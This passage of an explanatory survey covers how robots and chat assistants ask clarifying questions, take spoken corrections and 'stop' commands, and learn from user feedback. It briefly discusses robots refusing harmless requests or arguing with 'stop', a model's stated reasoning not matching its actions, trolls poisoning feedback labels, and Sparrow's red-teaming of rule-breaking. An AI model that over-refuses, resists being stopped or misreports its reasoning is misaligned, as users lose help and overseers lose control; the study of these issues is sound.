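The target doesn't apply separately to requests the robot carries out without asking, either. In the kitchen, KnowNo planned wrongly 13% of the time and acted without asking 33% of the time. If all the wrong plans came from requests it didn't ask about, it was wrong on about 39% of those requests. If they all came from questions that left out the right option, the person could have stopped the robot each time. The overall rates fit either case. KnowNo also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it is no more likely to ask about a metal bowl in a microwave than about a block on the wrong side of a plate.

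A robot that is right 85% of the time at each step would get through five independent steps without a mistake only 44% of the time. For multi-step tasks, KnowNo therefore uses each whole task as one calibration example and scores it by the step where the model gave the right action its lowest probability. A cut-off low enough for that step is low enough for all the others, so the guarantee covers the complete task. But a longer task is more likely to include a difficult step, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more questions.

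KnowNo's guarantee depends on new requests resembling the calibration examples. Suppose the examples come from a kitchen with one of everything, where the model is nearly always confident and right, and the cut-off is 0.60. The robot then moves to a house with two bowls. The model gives the metal one 0.65, no other option reaches the cut-off, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. The robot gets no warning that the guarantee no longer holds. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples in the user's own home, which would help until the home's contents change. They drew their test scenes from the same source as their calibration scenes, so their results don't measure how badly a change of home would affect KnowNo.

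KnowNo also assumes that people answer its questions correctly. If the robot asks for help with 67% of requests and the person picks the wrong option 5% of the time, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 82%. It could fall much further if the robot asks so many questions that the person stops reading them.

The model also needs a correct list of the objects in the scene, and the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen plan. Failures of this kind presumably cause most of the gap between 87% and 76% in the kitchen. Ren and colleagues acknowledge all these assumptions and suggest including errors by people, cameras and motors in the calibration.

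### Harder kitchens

A robot could satisfy the guarantee by always asking, as long as the right option was on its list. Minimizing questions is a separate aim, and KnowNo's lists are as short as possible only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested this second aim with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks described in text. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there is also a glass one.

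They expected a good robot to ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but not about things most people know, such as whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

On KnowNo's original tasks, Ivanova and colleagues got results similar to the published ones, with the robot asking for help 80% of the time and succeeding 79% of the time. On their own tasks, which involve more steps and objects, KnowNo and two other methods based on conformal prediction typically asked either always or never. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually produced more accurate answers than the conformal methods.

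These results are weaker evidence against the guarantee than they seem, because the researchers scored answers by matching keywords and used only 100 calibration examples. They also tested older models such as GPT-4, and their text and table disagree about how well the methods distinguished the tasks in each pair. Still, a guarantee about keeping the right option is of little use if the robot asks about every mug and vegetable.

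### Training a robot to ask

KnowNo adds a statistical check to an existing model, whereas other researchers train the agent itself to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, gave a simulated robot requests such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in homes that contained several cups. Unlike a robot using KnowNo, this one had no list of objects and had to explore to find them. At each step it could use one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, or ask a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, size or location.

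Like DialFRED's questioner, the robot learned by trial and error, but a language model helped supply its rewards. That model had access to the simulator's data, including which cup the user wanted, and worked out which sequences of questions would identify it. The trained robot beat all the alternatives, including GPT-4o, by 40.3% in new homes and by 19.1% on tasks that needed more questions than those in training. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only progress on the task and not good questions, the robot did little better than chance.

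In this experiment, answers were always available and the robot's skills always worked. A real robot also has to carry out physical actions, such as gripping a cup, and learning to do that can interfere with learning to talk.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a physical arm in *Ask-to-Clarify*. Their system uses a small vision-language model as a planner and a separate network to move the arm. They first trained the planner on 1,150 artificial conversations in which a vague instruction led to one or more questions and then a clear instruction. The planner learned to produce markers that control whether the software asks, acts or refuses. The researchers then trained the arm on 410 human demonstrations.

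When this second round of training changed the planner, even partly, the planner lost the ability to hold a clarifying conversation. The robot could no longer work out what the user wanted and failed the tasks completely. The researchers solved the problem by freezing the planner and training only the motor network and a small adapter between the two. The robot then succeeded in 93% of trials on the simplest type of task, placing fruit on a plate.

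Over 11 tasks with 20 trials each, the complete system succeeded 82.7% of the time. A leading vision-language-action model, π0, managed 79.1%, even though it received clear instructions and had nothing to ask about. When π0 was paired with a planner 36 times as large as Lin and colleagues', it reached 78.2% from vague instructions. Combining talking and moving in one system therefore made little difference to success, though the combined system needed a much smaller planner. It is also only partly unified, since the solution was to keep motor training away from the part that talks.

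Lin and colleagues show that a robot can ask a sensible question and then do a delicate task with its hand, at least in familiar situations. The conversations used for training covered the same four types of task as the tests and started from images in the same demonstrations. The robot also received a vague instruction in every main trial, so always asking would not have hurt its results. It did about as well when the researchers gave it clear instructions, but they don't report how often it asked unnecessary questions.

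### Looking before asking

Sometimes the robot can find the missing information itself. If a person asks for the box marked "A" and the robot can't see the tops of the boxes, it should move its camera. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) built a robot arm with a camera on its hand and let a vision-language model choose between looking from another angle, asking a question and selecting an object.

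The experiment tested four methods once each in nine scenes with boxes and books, for 36 trials in all. The method that let the robot move its camera found the right object every time. Two methods that could ask questions but not move the camera were right in seven scenes, and a method that simply chose from the first image was clearly right in two. With only one trial per method in each scene, the exact scores mean little, but the reasons for the failures are informative.

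Both methods that relied on questions failed when the requested medicine was outside the camera's view, because they could only offer the person a choice between the wrong boxes. In one of these scenes, the robot asked about a visible box and the person said "Yes", although it wasn't the medicine they had requested. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people don't give wrong answers like this.

Moving the camera before asking also improved the questions. In another scene, a robot with a fixed camera asked whether the person meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The person replied with the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated its question. The robot that had moved its camera could read the name on the medicine box and included it in its first question.

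Looking takes time, however. The robot took 16 new views to find which of two books with the same title was the first volume, while the two methods that relied on questions each needed one question. Liu and Yang distinguish facts about the world, which a camera can supply, from the person's wishes, which it can't. A robot also needs to weigh the effort of looking against that of asking, because a person nearby may know the answer.

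### Whether asking has become reliable

Robots can now ask useful questions in laboratory tasks where researchers chose the kinds of ambiguity in advance. The evidence that robots can notice what is missing from an ordinary request is much weaker.

To ask for help, a robot must recognise that it doesn't have enough information to answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. They showed 50 people videos filmed inside homes and had them write 500 questions for a robot. About a third of the questions (32.4%) lacked something the robot would need. For example, some referred to "the white cabinet" when there were several, and others asked who had put a vase on a table when the video showed only the vase.

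The researchers then built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and 1,636 that it could answer. People declined 91% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43%, and GPT-5 declined 22%.

The models' performance depended heavily on what information was missing. Gemini declined 86% of questions about facts that the video couldn't show, but only 4% of those that could refer to more than one object. No model in the main comparison declined more than 11% of this second type, while people declined 89%. These questions are the most like "put the cup near me" in a room with three cups, and are the ones that SHRDLU could detect by counting. Newer models may do better, but Wu and colleagues found that larger models, better prompts and more reasoning brought only small gains.

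A robot also has to recognise when a short request is clear enough. To test this, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, took detailed household instructions and removed words that the robot shouldn't need. For example, "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Three reviewers had to agree that each short version still had only one meaning in its scene. The resulting test, VagueBench, has 1,303 pairs of instructions.

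Six agents completed an average of about 20% fewer tasks with the short versions. GPT-4o, for example, completed about 40% instead of 49%. In ten trials with a real robot arm, shortening the instruction from "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table" reduced success from 50% to 10%.

The agents in VagueBench weren't supposed to ask questions, so Qu and colleagues didn't measure how often they would have asked. But the results are a problem for any method that treats a model's uncertainty as a sign that the person was unclear. If the model becomes less certain as well as less accurate when instructions get shorter, the robot will ask people to add details they had sensibly left out.

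## Spoken corrections to robots at work

A person who gives a short request can still add details once the robot starts moving. For example, someone who has asked a robot to pack a bag can say "move to the left" when its gripper closes on empty air. Unlike the approval buttons in CerealBar, this remark tells the robot what to do instead. It can fix the current grasp, and if the robot learns from it, the person may not have to repeat it later.

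In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a two-armed robot that uses corrections in both ways. Their system, YAY Robot, has two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and chooses a short phrase, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the phrase and the current images into joint movements. Because the high-level policy gives its instructions in ordinary words, a person can take over from it at any moment by talking.

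### One correction, two effects

Suppose the robot is packing a tape holder into a small plastic bag and its gripper comes down too far to the right. The person says "stop", and the robot pauses. The person then says "move to the left". The low-level policy receives this phrase instead of the one the high-level policy had chosen, and the arm moves left. The high-level policy then takes over again, and the robot retries the grasp.

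The software also saves the phrase with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it, since people take time to react. Shi and colleagues later retrain the high-level policy on the original recordings plus the saved corrections. The policy becomes more likely to choose "move to the left" by itself in similar scenes. It doesn't learn to move left in every scene, which would ruin the next attempt if the tape holder were on the other side.

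The retraining leaves the low-level policy unchanged, so the correction works only if that policy can already follow the phrase. For the bag task, operators steered the arms through 1,170 recordings and said aloud what they were about to do, using 1,054 different commands. When they made a mistake, they pressed a separate foot pedal and narrated the correction. The software could then remove the movement just before the correction, so the policy would learn the recovery without the mistake.

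The researchers tested three jobs, with 20 trials of each method. The people who gave the corrections had no background in robotics or computer science.

| Job | Success at the last stage, without corrections | Gain while a person corrected | Gain after retraining, with nobody correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge in a bag | 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
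| Scoop three ingredients into a bag of trail mix | 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Wipe 12 sticky sweets off a plate | 60% of the sweets | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Each range of gains covers the stages of one job, so a robot that had never packed all three items did so in at least 20% of trials after retraining. With 20 trials, a gain of 15 points means three more successes, so the individual figures are rough, but they all show improvement.

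The retraining needed little new data. For the bag, the corrections came to about 2,000 short segments, compared with more than 41,000 in the original recordings. Those recordings already contained corrective phrases, but the high-level policy rarely chose them before retraining. Afterward it chose them more often, such as "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

The robot often failed even when a person corrected it. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy. Rosie's built-in actions limited its teachers in the same way.

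### Guidance from start to finish

An earlier robot had only the lower of these two levels, and a person supplied the rest. In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained an arm to push eight plastic blocks around a board. Operators steered the arm for 2,700 hours. Other workers watched the recordings, marked short stretches that showed a recognisable action, and described each as a command, such as "push the red star to the top center of the board". The policy learned by behavioural cloning and chose a new movement five times a second, so a new command could take effect almost at once.

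The arm carried out short commands an estimated 93.5% of the time, based on ten trials of each of 20 commands chosen at random from about 87,000. The researchers then gave it longer goals, such as arranging the blocks in a smiley face. The arm reached 85% of these goals when a person watched and gave commands as it worked, compared with 25% when the person had to choose all the commands in advance.

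Failed commands alone don't explain this gap. People who planned ahead gave 6.5 commands on average. If each had an independent 93.5% chance of success, all of them would succeed about 65% of the time. But a command can succeed and still leave a block slightly out of place, because a block pushed at a single point tends to slide and turn unpredictably. People can't plan for that, but someone watching the robot can correct it by saying "a bit to the left".

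Live spoken guidance took an average of 15 commands per goal, and the robot arm was no better at making smiley faces afterwards. But the person does not have to watch one robot constantly. Lynch and colleagues had one operator guide four robots through the same job by voice, speaking to each when it needed a new command.

### Editing the faulty movement

OLAF, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Texas at Austin, uses corrections to change the policy that moves the robot's arm. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that should pick up tomato sauce but moves to the right. The user presses a stop button and tells it to move to its left. Users typed their corrections in the experiments, but the researchers expect speech recognition to replace the keyboard.

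The robot probably went wrong a second or two before the user pressed the button, so OLAF edits that last stretch of the recording. It sends GPT-4 the user's words, the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers, and a list of small movements, each in a single direction. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the correction, and OLAF adds it to every action in the stretch. If the arm had been moving 5 millimetres forward and 10 to the right at each step, and GPT-4 chose 20 to the left, the edited action would be 5 forward and 10 to the left. OLAF then trains the policy to copy the edited recording.

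Averaging the results from four simulated tasks shows how much the words contributed:

| How OLAF edited the recordings | Average success after training |
|---|---|
| No editing | 46.0% |
| GPT-4 received no correction | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 received a short remark, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 received a remark that also gave a direction | 63.8% |

More than half of the total gain came without any correction from the user. GPT-4 had the task and the exact positions of everything, which was often enough to work out a better movement. However, most of this gain came from one task with a coffee machine. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 raised the average only from 56.0% to 58.8% without corrections, and to 68.0% with detailed ones. Short corrections generally added little, presumably because GPT-4 could already infer that the gripper should approach the cup.

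On a physical arm, success rose from 35.3% to 73.5% for putting two items in a bin, and from 52.9% to 70.6% for a longer task with a drawer and a basket. Each figure comes from 34 trials. Here a person had also taken control of the arm to repair its mistakes, and both versions of the policy learned from those repairs. Without the editing, the policy copied the mistake as well as the repair. If the robot had dropped a can in the recording, the new policy could drop one too and couldn't always recover.

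OLAF depends on a text list of object positions. On the real arm, separate software estimated these positions from camera images. An error in these estimates could lead GPT-4 to choose the wrong edit, which the policy would then learn.

### Learning to need fewer corrections

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to make better use of corrections in general. Thirty-five people who were neither researchers nor engineers typed instructions to five kinds of simulated robot, including a robot dog and a pair of arms. Google's PaLM 2 answered each message with a short program that scored possible movements, for example by how close they brought the gripper to an apple. A planner then found movements with high scores. The person watched the result and typed a correction, and PaLM 2 wrote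 a new program. A session failed if seven rounds of feedback weren't enough.

The researchers trained PaLM 2 on 299 successful sessions, including what the users had typed. Before each reply, the model writes eight versions of how the rest of the conversation might go, including the user's likely corrections. The software picks the version that reaches success in the fewest turns and uses only the first reply from it. After the user answers, the model writes eight new versions. This resembles model predictive control, an engineering method in which a machine plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again.

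Liang and colleagues compared this with a model trained to jump straight to the final program. These are the results on tasks that neither model had trained on:

| Model | Success after the first message | Additional success after corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% |
| Trained to predict the final program | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained to predict whole conversations | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

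The model trained on final programs did best on the first attempt. But when that attempt failed, corrections led to success in only 31% of its sessions, compared with 48% for the model trained on conversations and 27% for the original model. Training the model to predict conversations therefore seems to have improved its responses to corrections as well as its first attempts.

After training, the average number of messages in a successful session fell from 2.4 to 1.9. On eight tasks with real robots, success rose from 53.8% to 75%, but the average stayed at 2.9 messages. This average is slightly unfair to the trained model because it leaves out failed sessions. For example, the original model got the robot dog to hop in one session out of four, using two messages, while the trained model succeeded in all four, with an average of 2.3 messages. The real-robot results are preliminary because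 each task had only four or five sessions.

### Remarks that need interpreting

A person clearing a table with a robot is at least as likely to say "That's not trash" as "Move to the left," but only the second describes a movement. YAY Robot would send "That's not trash" straight to its low-level policy, which has learned to follow descriptions of movements. The remark first has to be translated into an instruction such as "Put the bowl back."

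*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to the upper level of its system, a vision-language model that directs π0, the vision-language-action model that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. The upper model receives the camera images and the person's words. It writes a short command for π0 and can add a sentence for the robot to speak. It runs again after one second, or immediately if the person interrupts. If the person says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the upper model can identify the bowl from the images and command π0 to put it down.

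To train the upper model, the researchers needed many examples of people making requests and interrupting. They had recordings of the robot at work, divided into steps of one to three seconds, but hardly any conversation. So they showed another vision-language model the images and name of each step, and had it invent something a person might have said beforehand. For a step in which the robot picks up a KitKat, it might invent "Can you get me something sweet?" SIMA 2's bridge data was made the same way, by adding plausible dialogue to finished recordings.

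The team tested the robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per method for each job. A human judge who didn't know which method was running decided whether each command suited the person's request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o often lost track of the situation once the robot was holding something, and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle". π0 with no upper model didn't react to interruptions.

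Without training on the invented conversations, the upper model still described the scene well, but it ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in a sandwich for someone who had asked for none. Splitting the work between two models also helped. π0 alone, trained on the same conversations, often went back to clearing everything off the table.

Hi Robot's accuracy scores are averages over commands, so they don't measure how reliably it obeys a limit. If making a sandwich takes ten commands and nine are right, the accuracy is 90% whether the wrong command adds a second slice of cheese or adds pickles for someone who may be allergic to them. A user who states a limit needs to know how many sandwiches violated it.

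When a person took over the upper level, π0 worked almost flawlessly. In YAY Robot, by contrast, the low-level policy was the weak part. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but it suggests that as robots get better at movement, more of their remaining mistakes will come from misunderstanding what the person meant.

Hi Robot handles an interruption without storing it for later training. After saying "leave it alone", the person can signal when the robot may return to its earlier task. Combining Hi Robot's interpretation with YAY Robot's retraining would again require deciding which remarks should become permanent rules.

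Shi and colleagues expect the two levels to merge into a single model. Google DeepMind is also working on combining reasoning with movement, in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). As with SIMA 2, the reasoning a robot announces may not be what drives its movement.

### Orders a robot should refuse

A robot that accepts corrections at any moment will also accept bad ones. YAY Robot's commands include "move towards me", which is dangerous if the arm is holding a knife rather than a sponge. The person's words bypass the high-level policy, and the low-level policy can only produce movements, so neither can reject an unsafe command.

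Hi Robot's design at least allows for refusal, since every remark passes through a model that can see what the gripper is holding and can talk. But it is unclear whether the model would refuse. The invented conversations used to train it all lead to a step that the robot really carried out, so they contain many examples of complying and few of declining. The tests, which covered three jobs, scored how well the robot did what people wanted, so never refusing would not have lowered its score.

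A fair test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. "Bring me the knife" is ordinary in a kitchen, so a robot that refuses every request involving knives is safe but can't help with cooking. The right response often depends on the scene, such as whether the person asking is a cook or a small child, and tests that use only written orders would miss this.

A robot also shouldn't refuse orders that make it do less. If a person says "put it down" or "stop", arguing is almost always worse than complying.

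### Telling a robot to stop

In one scene of a 2026 demonstration by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, a humanoid robot is adjusting a hospital bed when a person tells it to stop, and it stops immediately. The robot runs on UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3, a single model for hearing, vision and whole-body control. Unitree claims that the model keeps working stably through interruptions and unexpected changes, according to the Bulgarian news report *Unitree представи AI модел, който позволява на хуманоидни роботи да мислят* (Dir.bg).

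One successful stop in a company's own video is weak evidence. *Robotul care nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*, on the Romanian site Playtech, points out that the demonstration can't replace independent tests, and that the error rate and the reaction time in dangerous situations are unknown. The video also doesn't show how many attempts the company made, or what happens when two people are talking or the bed's motor is loud.

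Even a good spoken stop command can't replace an emergency stop button, which normally cuts the power or applies the brakes through its own circuit, whatever the AI model is doing. A spoken "stop" has to reach the microphone over the noise of the room and the robot's motors. Software must then recognise the word, the model must interpret it as an order, and the policy must produce the right movement. A failure at any of these points leaves the robot moving.

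Delay matters too. If a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second and the software takes one second to respond, the hand travels another 50 centimetres after the person finishes speaking. People also need time to react before pressing a button, but the button doesn't add a second of processing.

If a robot's software misses one spoken "stop" in 100 and the staff of a care home say it ten times a day, the robot will fail to stop about once every ten days. Programmers can make the software more sensitive, but then it will also react to a television or to someone telling a colleague to stop worrying. Stopping by mistake can cause harm if the robot is helping a patient stand up.

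The word "stop" can be ambiguous. For the hospital bed, it means holding still. But if a robot is squeezing someone's fingers, the person wants it to let go, and holding still would keep the fingers trapped. Ordinary emergency buttons have the same problem, so engineers have to decide in advance what each machine should do when it halts. A model could choose between freezing and letting go based on the situation, but then the person's safety would depend on the model being right.

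Speech is still a useful second way to stop a robot, particularly for a patient who can't reach a button or someone whose hands are full. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a report from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, recommends that robots recover from misunderstandings with gestures and movement as well as words. A robot that may have heard "stop" could slow down while it checks, which does little harm if it misheard. Most interactive systems of the time needed tightly controlled behaviour from their users, according to the report, and a frightened person is unlikely to provide that.

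An independent test could play "stop" to a working robot at random moments, in different voices and at different noise levels. It would record every miss, every false alarm and how far the robot moved before halting, and the slowest responses would matter more than the average.

In August 2026, Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing said that the company had held off on large-scale deployment because its robots weren't efficient or adaptable enough. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) describes the milestone he has in mind as robots that complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by voice or text. An 80% success rate would be impressive for tidying a room but too low for obeying "stop", because the robot would keep moving one time in five.

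## Chat assistants: learning from conversation without a body

YAY Robot turned spoken corrections into training data, but only while somebody stood next to it. A chat assistant can collect far more corrections because its users type them during normal use. If it misunderstands a request, the user may reply "no, I meant the other one", which gives some information about what the assistant should have done. Learning from that reply is hard because it doesn't come with a score or a correct answer in a fixed format.

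Researchers at Facebook (later Meta) worked on this problem for several years, partly with a text adventure game. Other researchers trained simulated robots on people's preferences, and that method later became a standard way to train chat assistants.

### Predicting what the teacher will reply

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) used very short stories. In one, Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, and Mary travels to the kitchen. A scripted teacher then asks where Mary is. If the learner says "bedroom", the teacher may reply, "No, the answer is kitchen."

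A network could simply copy the learner's recorded answers, but many of them are wrong. It could copy only the answers that earned a separate reward, but it would then ignore the teacher's corrections. Weston's alternative, *forward prediction*, trains the network to predict the teacher's reply. The network gives each possible answer a probability, then combines the answers and marks the one the learner gave:

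o = Σ pᵢ · (yᵢ + β · [yᵢ is the learner's answer])

Here yᵢ is a list of numbers representing answer i, pᵢ is its probability, and β is the mark, which the network also learns. The term in square brackets equals 1 for the learner's answer and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.05. The mark is multiplied by 0.9 if the learner said "kitchen", so the next layers can predict a "yes", and by 0.05 if the learner said "bedroom", so they can predict a "no". The network can't predict these replies well unless it gives the right answer the highest probability, so it learns to answer the questions too. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict the teacher's replies and kept the rest.

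These are the accuracies when only 10% of the learner's recorded answers were right:

| Help from the teacher | Copy all answers | Copy rewarded answers | Forward prediction | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with rewards | 28% | 92% | 54% | 92% |
| Corrections, with rewards | 37% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Corrections, no rewards | 34% | 22% | 98% | 99% |
| Corrections when the learner asks for help | 30% | 89% | 15% | 90% |

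The third row is surprising because the network learned just by predicting the replies, without any reward to indicate that "yes" is better than "no". Forward prediction did badly in the last row because the correction came a turn later, after the learner had asked for help.

The teacher's replies were unrealistically uniform, with six ways of saying yes and six of saying no. The learner's mistakes were also spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. When Weston made the learner give the same wrong answer in about half of its mistakes, forward prediction with yes-or-no replies reached only 68% accuracy. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) describes a related problem in which a model that learns while it talks may end up predicting the same thing for every input if one kind of feedback dominates.

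A companion study, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), places this research in the tradition of Winograd's work and SHRDLURN. Weston's teacher only had to reply, whereas SHRDLURN's players had to scroll to the right result.

### Copying the players of a fantasy game

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced LIGHT, a world of 663 places and 1,755 characters described entirely in text. Pairs of online workers played characters who could talk, handle objects and show feelings. In one scene, a king gives a servant his sceptre to polish, and the servant puts it in a bucket. Urbanek and colleagues contrast LIGHT with SHRDLURN and its successor Voxelurn, where only the human speaks.

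A model trained on these scenes learned to connect talk with action. When it played a servant and was asked "Can I have some drink?", it chose to give wine to another servant but water to a bear. The best model picked a character's real next line from 20 candidates 76.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people. The gap was wider in kinds of places missing from the training data, where the model scored 70.5% and people 91.8%.

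The team then opened a version of the game to the public, as described in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020). Each player acted out a scene with a model, and the researchers trained new models to imitate the players' lines. A player's line is a good example to copy even if the model's previous line made no sense, provided the player is trying to act well. Training on the model's own lines instead gave much worse results.

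More than 13,000 people played. Over three rounds of training, the model's accuracy at picking a player's real next line rose from 81.6% to 87.6%. The researchers paid only for advertising, so each line cost about a fifth as much as one from a paid worker. Players were 1.3 percentage points more likely to continue to another scene after a scene with a model trained on players' lines.

However, players were less likely to continue with a larger model, even though it contradicted itself less and stayed in its role better. Paid testers found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the less enjoyable partner.

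This method works because both speakers in a LIGHT conversation do the same kind of thing. With a chat assistant the roles differ, and a user who asks for a recipe doesn't want the assistant to learn to ask for recipes.

### Asking what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that also learned from its mistakes. It estimated from each message whether the person was satisfied. If they seemed satisfied, it saved the message as an example to copy. If they seemed dissatisfied, for example by typing "What are you talking about?", it apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?"

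About half the answers could be used in a conversation as written, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!" The researchers didn't clean up any of them. They trained the chatbot to predict the answer it would get, which extends Weston's forward prediction.

A chatbot trained on 20,000 messages between people picked the right reply from 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users and 60,000 answers to its question raised this to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with 131,000 messages between people, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. An answer to the chatbot's question helped about as much as three ordinary messages, presumably because it was about something the chatbot had got wrong.

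The researchers also compared ways of deciding when to ask. Judging dissatisfaction from the person's reply scored an F1 of 0.84, while asking when the model was unsure what to say scored 0.56. KnowNo also relies on the model's uncertainty, but small talk is a poor setting for that method. If someone mentions seafood, "I love it" and "fish is gross" are both reasonable replies, so an unsure chatbot isn't necessarily about to make a mistake. Waiting for a complaint is also less risky for a chatbot than for a robot, which by then would already have put the metal bowl in the microwave.

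### Feedback from the public

In 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot, which could search the internet and remember facts about the user. Its training data included the scenes from LIGHT, some of which had real players. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, and the chatbot might ask what it could have done better. It didn't learn immediately, because the researchers planned to retrain it in large batches.

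*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) examined which feedback was worth collecting. Paid workers tried earlier chatbots on about a thousand kinds of task, such as finding child-friendly resorts. If a reply was bad, the worker could say what was wrong, and then supply a better search query, point to the useful part of the search results or write a better reply. The conversation continued from the corrected version, so even a poor chatbot could reach the end of a task.

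| Feedback used to train BlenderBot 2 | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Comments in the worker's own words | 37.0% |
| Good or bad ratings | 37.8% |
| Better replies | 40.3% |
| Corrections to particular steps, such as the search | 42.0% |
| Corrections to steps, plus ratings | 47.0% |

Both rows with ratings used Director, a method in which the model judges both how likely each possible next word is and whether it suits a good reply. Free-form comments helped, but less than most other feedback. A model can copy a better search query directly, but a comment like "that's not what I asked" requires it to work out what to do differently, which the methods of 2022 weren't very good at.

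Members of the public gave feedback on only about 7% of the largest model's messages, liking 4% and marking about 3% as bad. This feedback wasn't fully reliable. When paid workers reviewed messages from a smaller version of the model, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. They also judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

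*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) measured how much hostile users could harm a program that learned from users' labels whether a message was safe. The program's error rate was 4% with honest users and 31% when half the users were "trolls" who gave false labels. Removing suspicious labels one by one reduced the rate to 19%. Also considering each user's whole record reduced it to 12%, since users who give one false label tend to give more. Even with perfect knowledge of who the trolls were, the rate would have been 8% rather than 4%, because discarding their labels leaves less data.

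A household robot couldn't rely on this defence because it has only a few people to compare, and a family member with unusual preferences might look like a troll.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that BlenderBot 3x, a successor trained on the public conversations, did better than BlenderBot 3 in human evaluations, though problems remained. So one round of public feedback improved the chatbot.

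### Finding the part the user objected to

Most users of later assistants also give feedback in passing, in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this feedback in two large collections of real chats. Training a model on what users had said, not just on whether they were pleased, improved its results on short, human-designed test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

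*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the model itself to interpret the complaint. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they said yes or no *only*. Current models can usually correct themselves after such a message. The method therefore compares the probability of each piece of the original answer before and after the model has read the complaint:

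signal = log P(piece | request, complaint) − log P(piece | request)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier pieces of the answer. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, and the complaint lowers this to 0.03. The signal is ln(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" stays the same, its signal is zero. A thumbs down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct part.

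The signal depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly and on the user being right. If the user insists that a correct answer is false and the model agrees, training on that conversation would teach it the mistake.

### From simulated robots to Sparrow

A person can also guide a model by choosing the better of two attempts. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

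Two years later, some of the same researchers replaced the clips with text. People compared ways of continuing a passage or summarising an article, and a language model learned to write what they preferred. By 2022, several companies were using RLHF to train chat assistants.

One of these assistants was DeepMind's Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). A rater's preference for one reply over another doesn't show whether the worse reply was dull or dangerous, so the Sparrow team wrote the limits on Sparrow's behaviour as separate rules in ordinary language, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human.

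In one task, raters talked with the assistant and chose the best of several possible replies. In the other, they tried to get it to break a single assigned rule, then judged whether they had succeeded. These conversations supplied examples of failures that ordinary users might rarely encounter.

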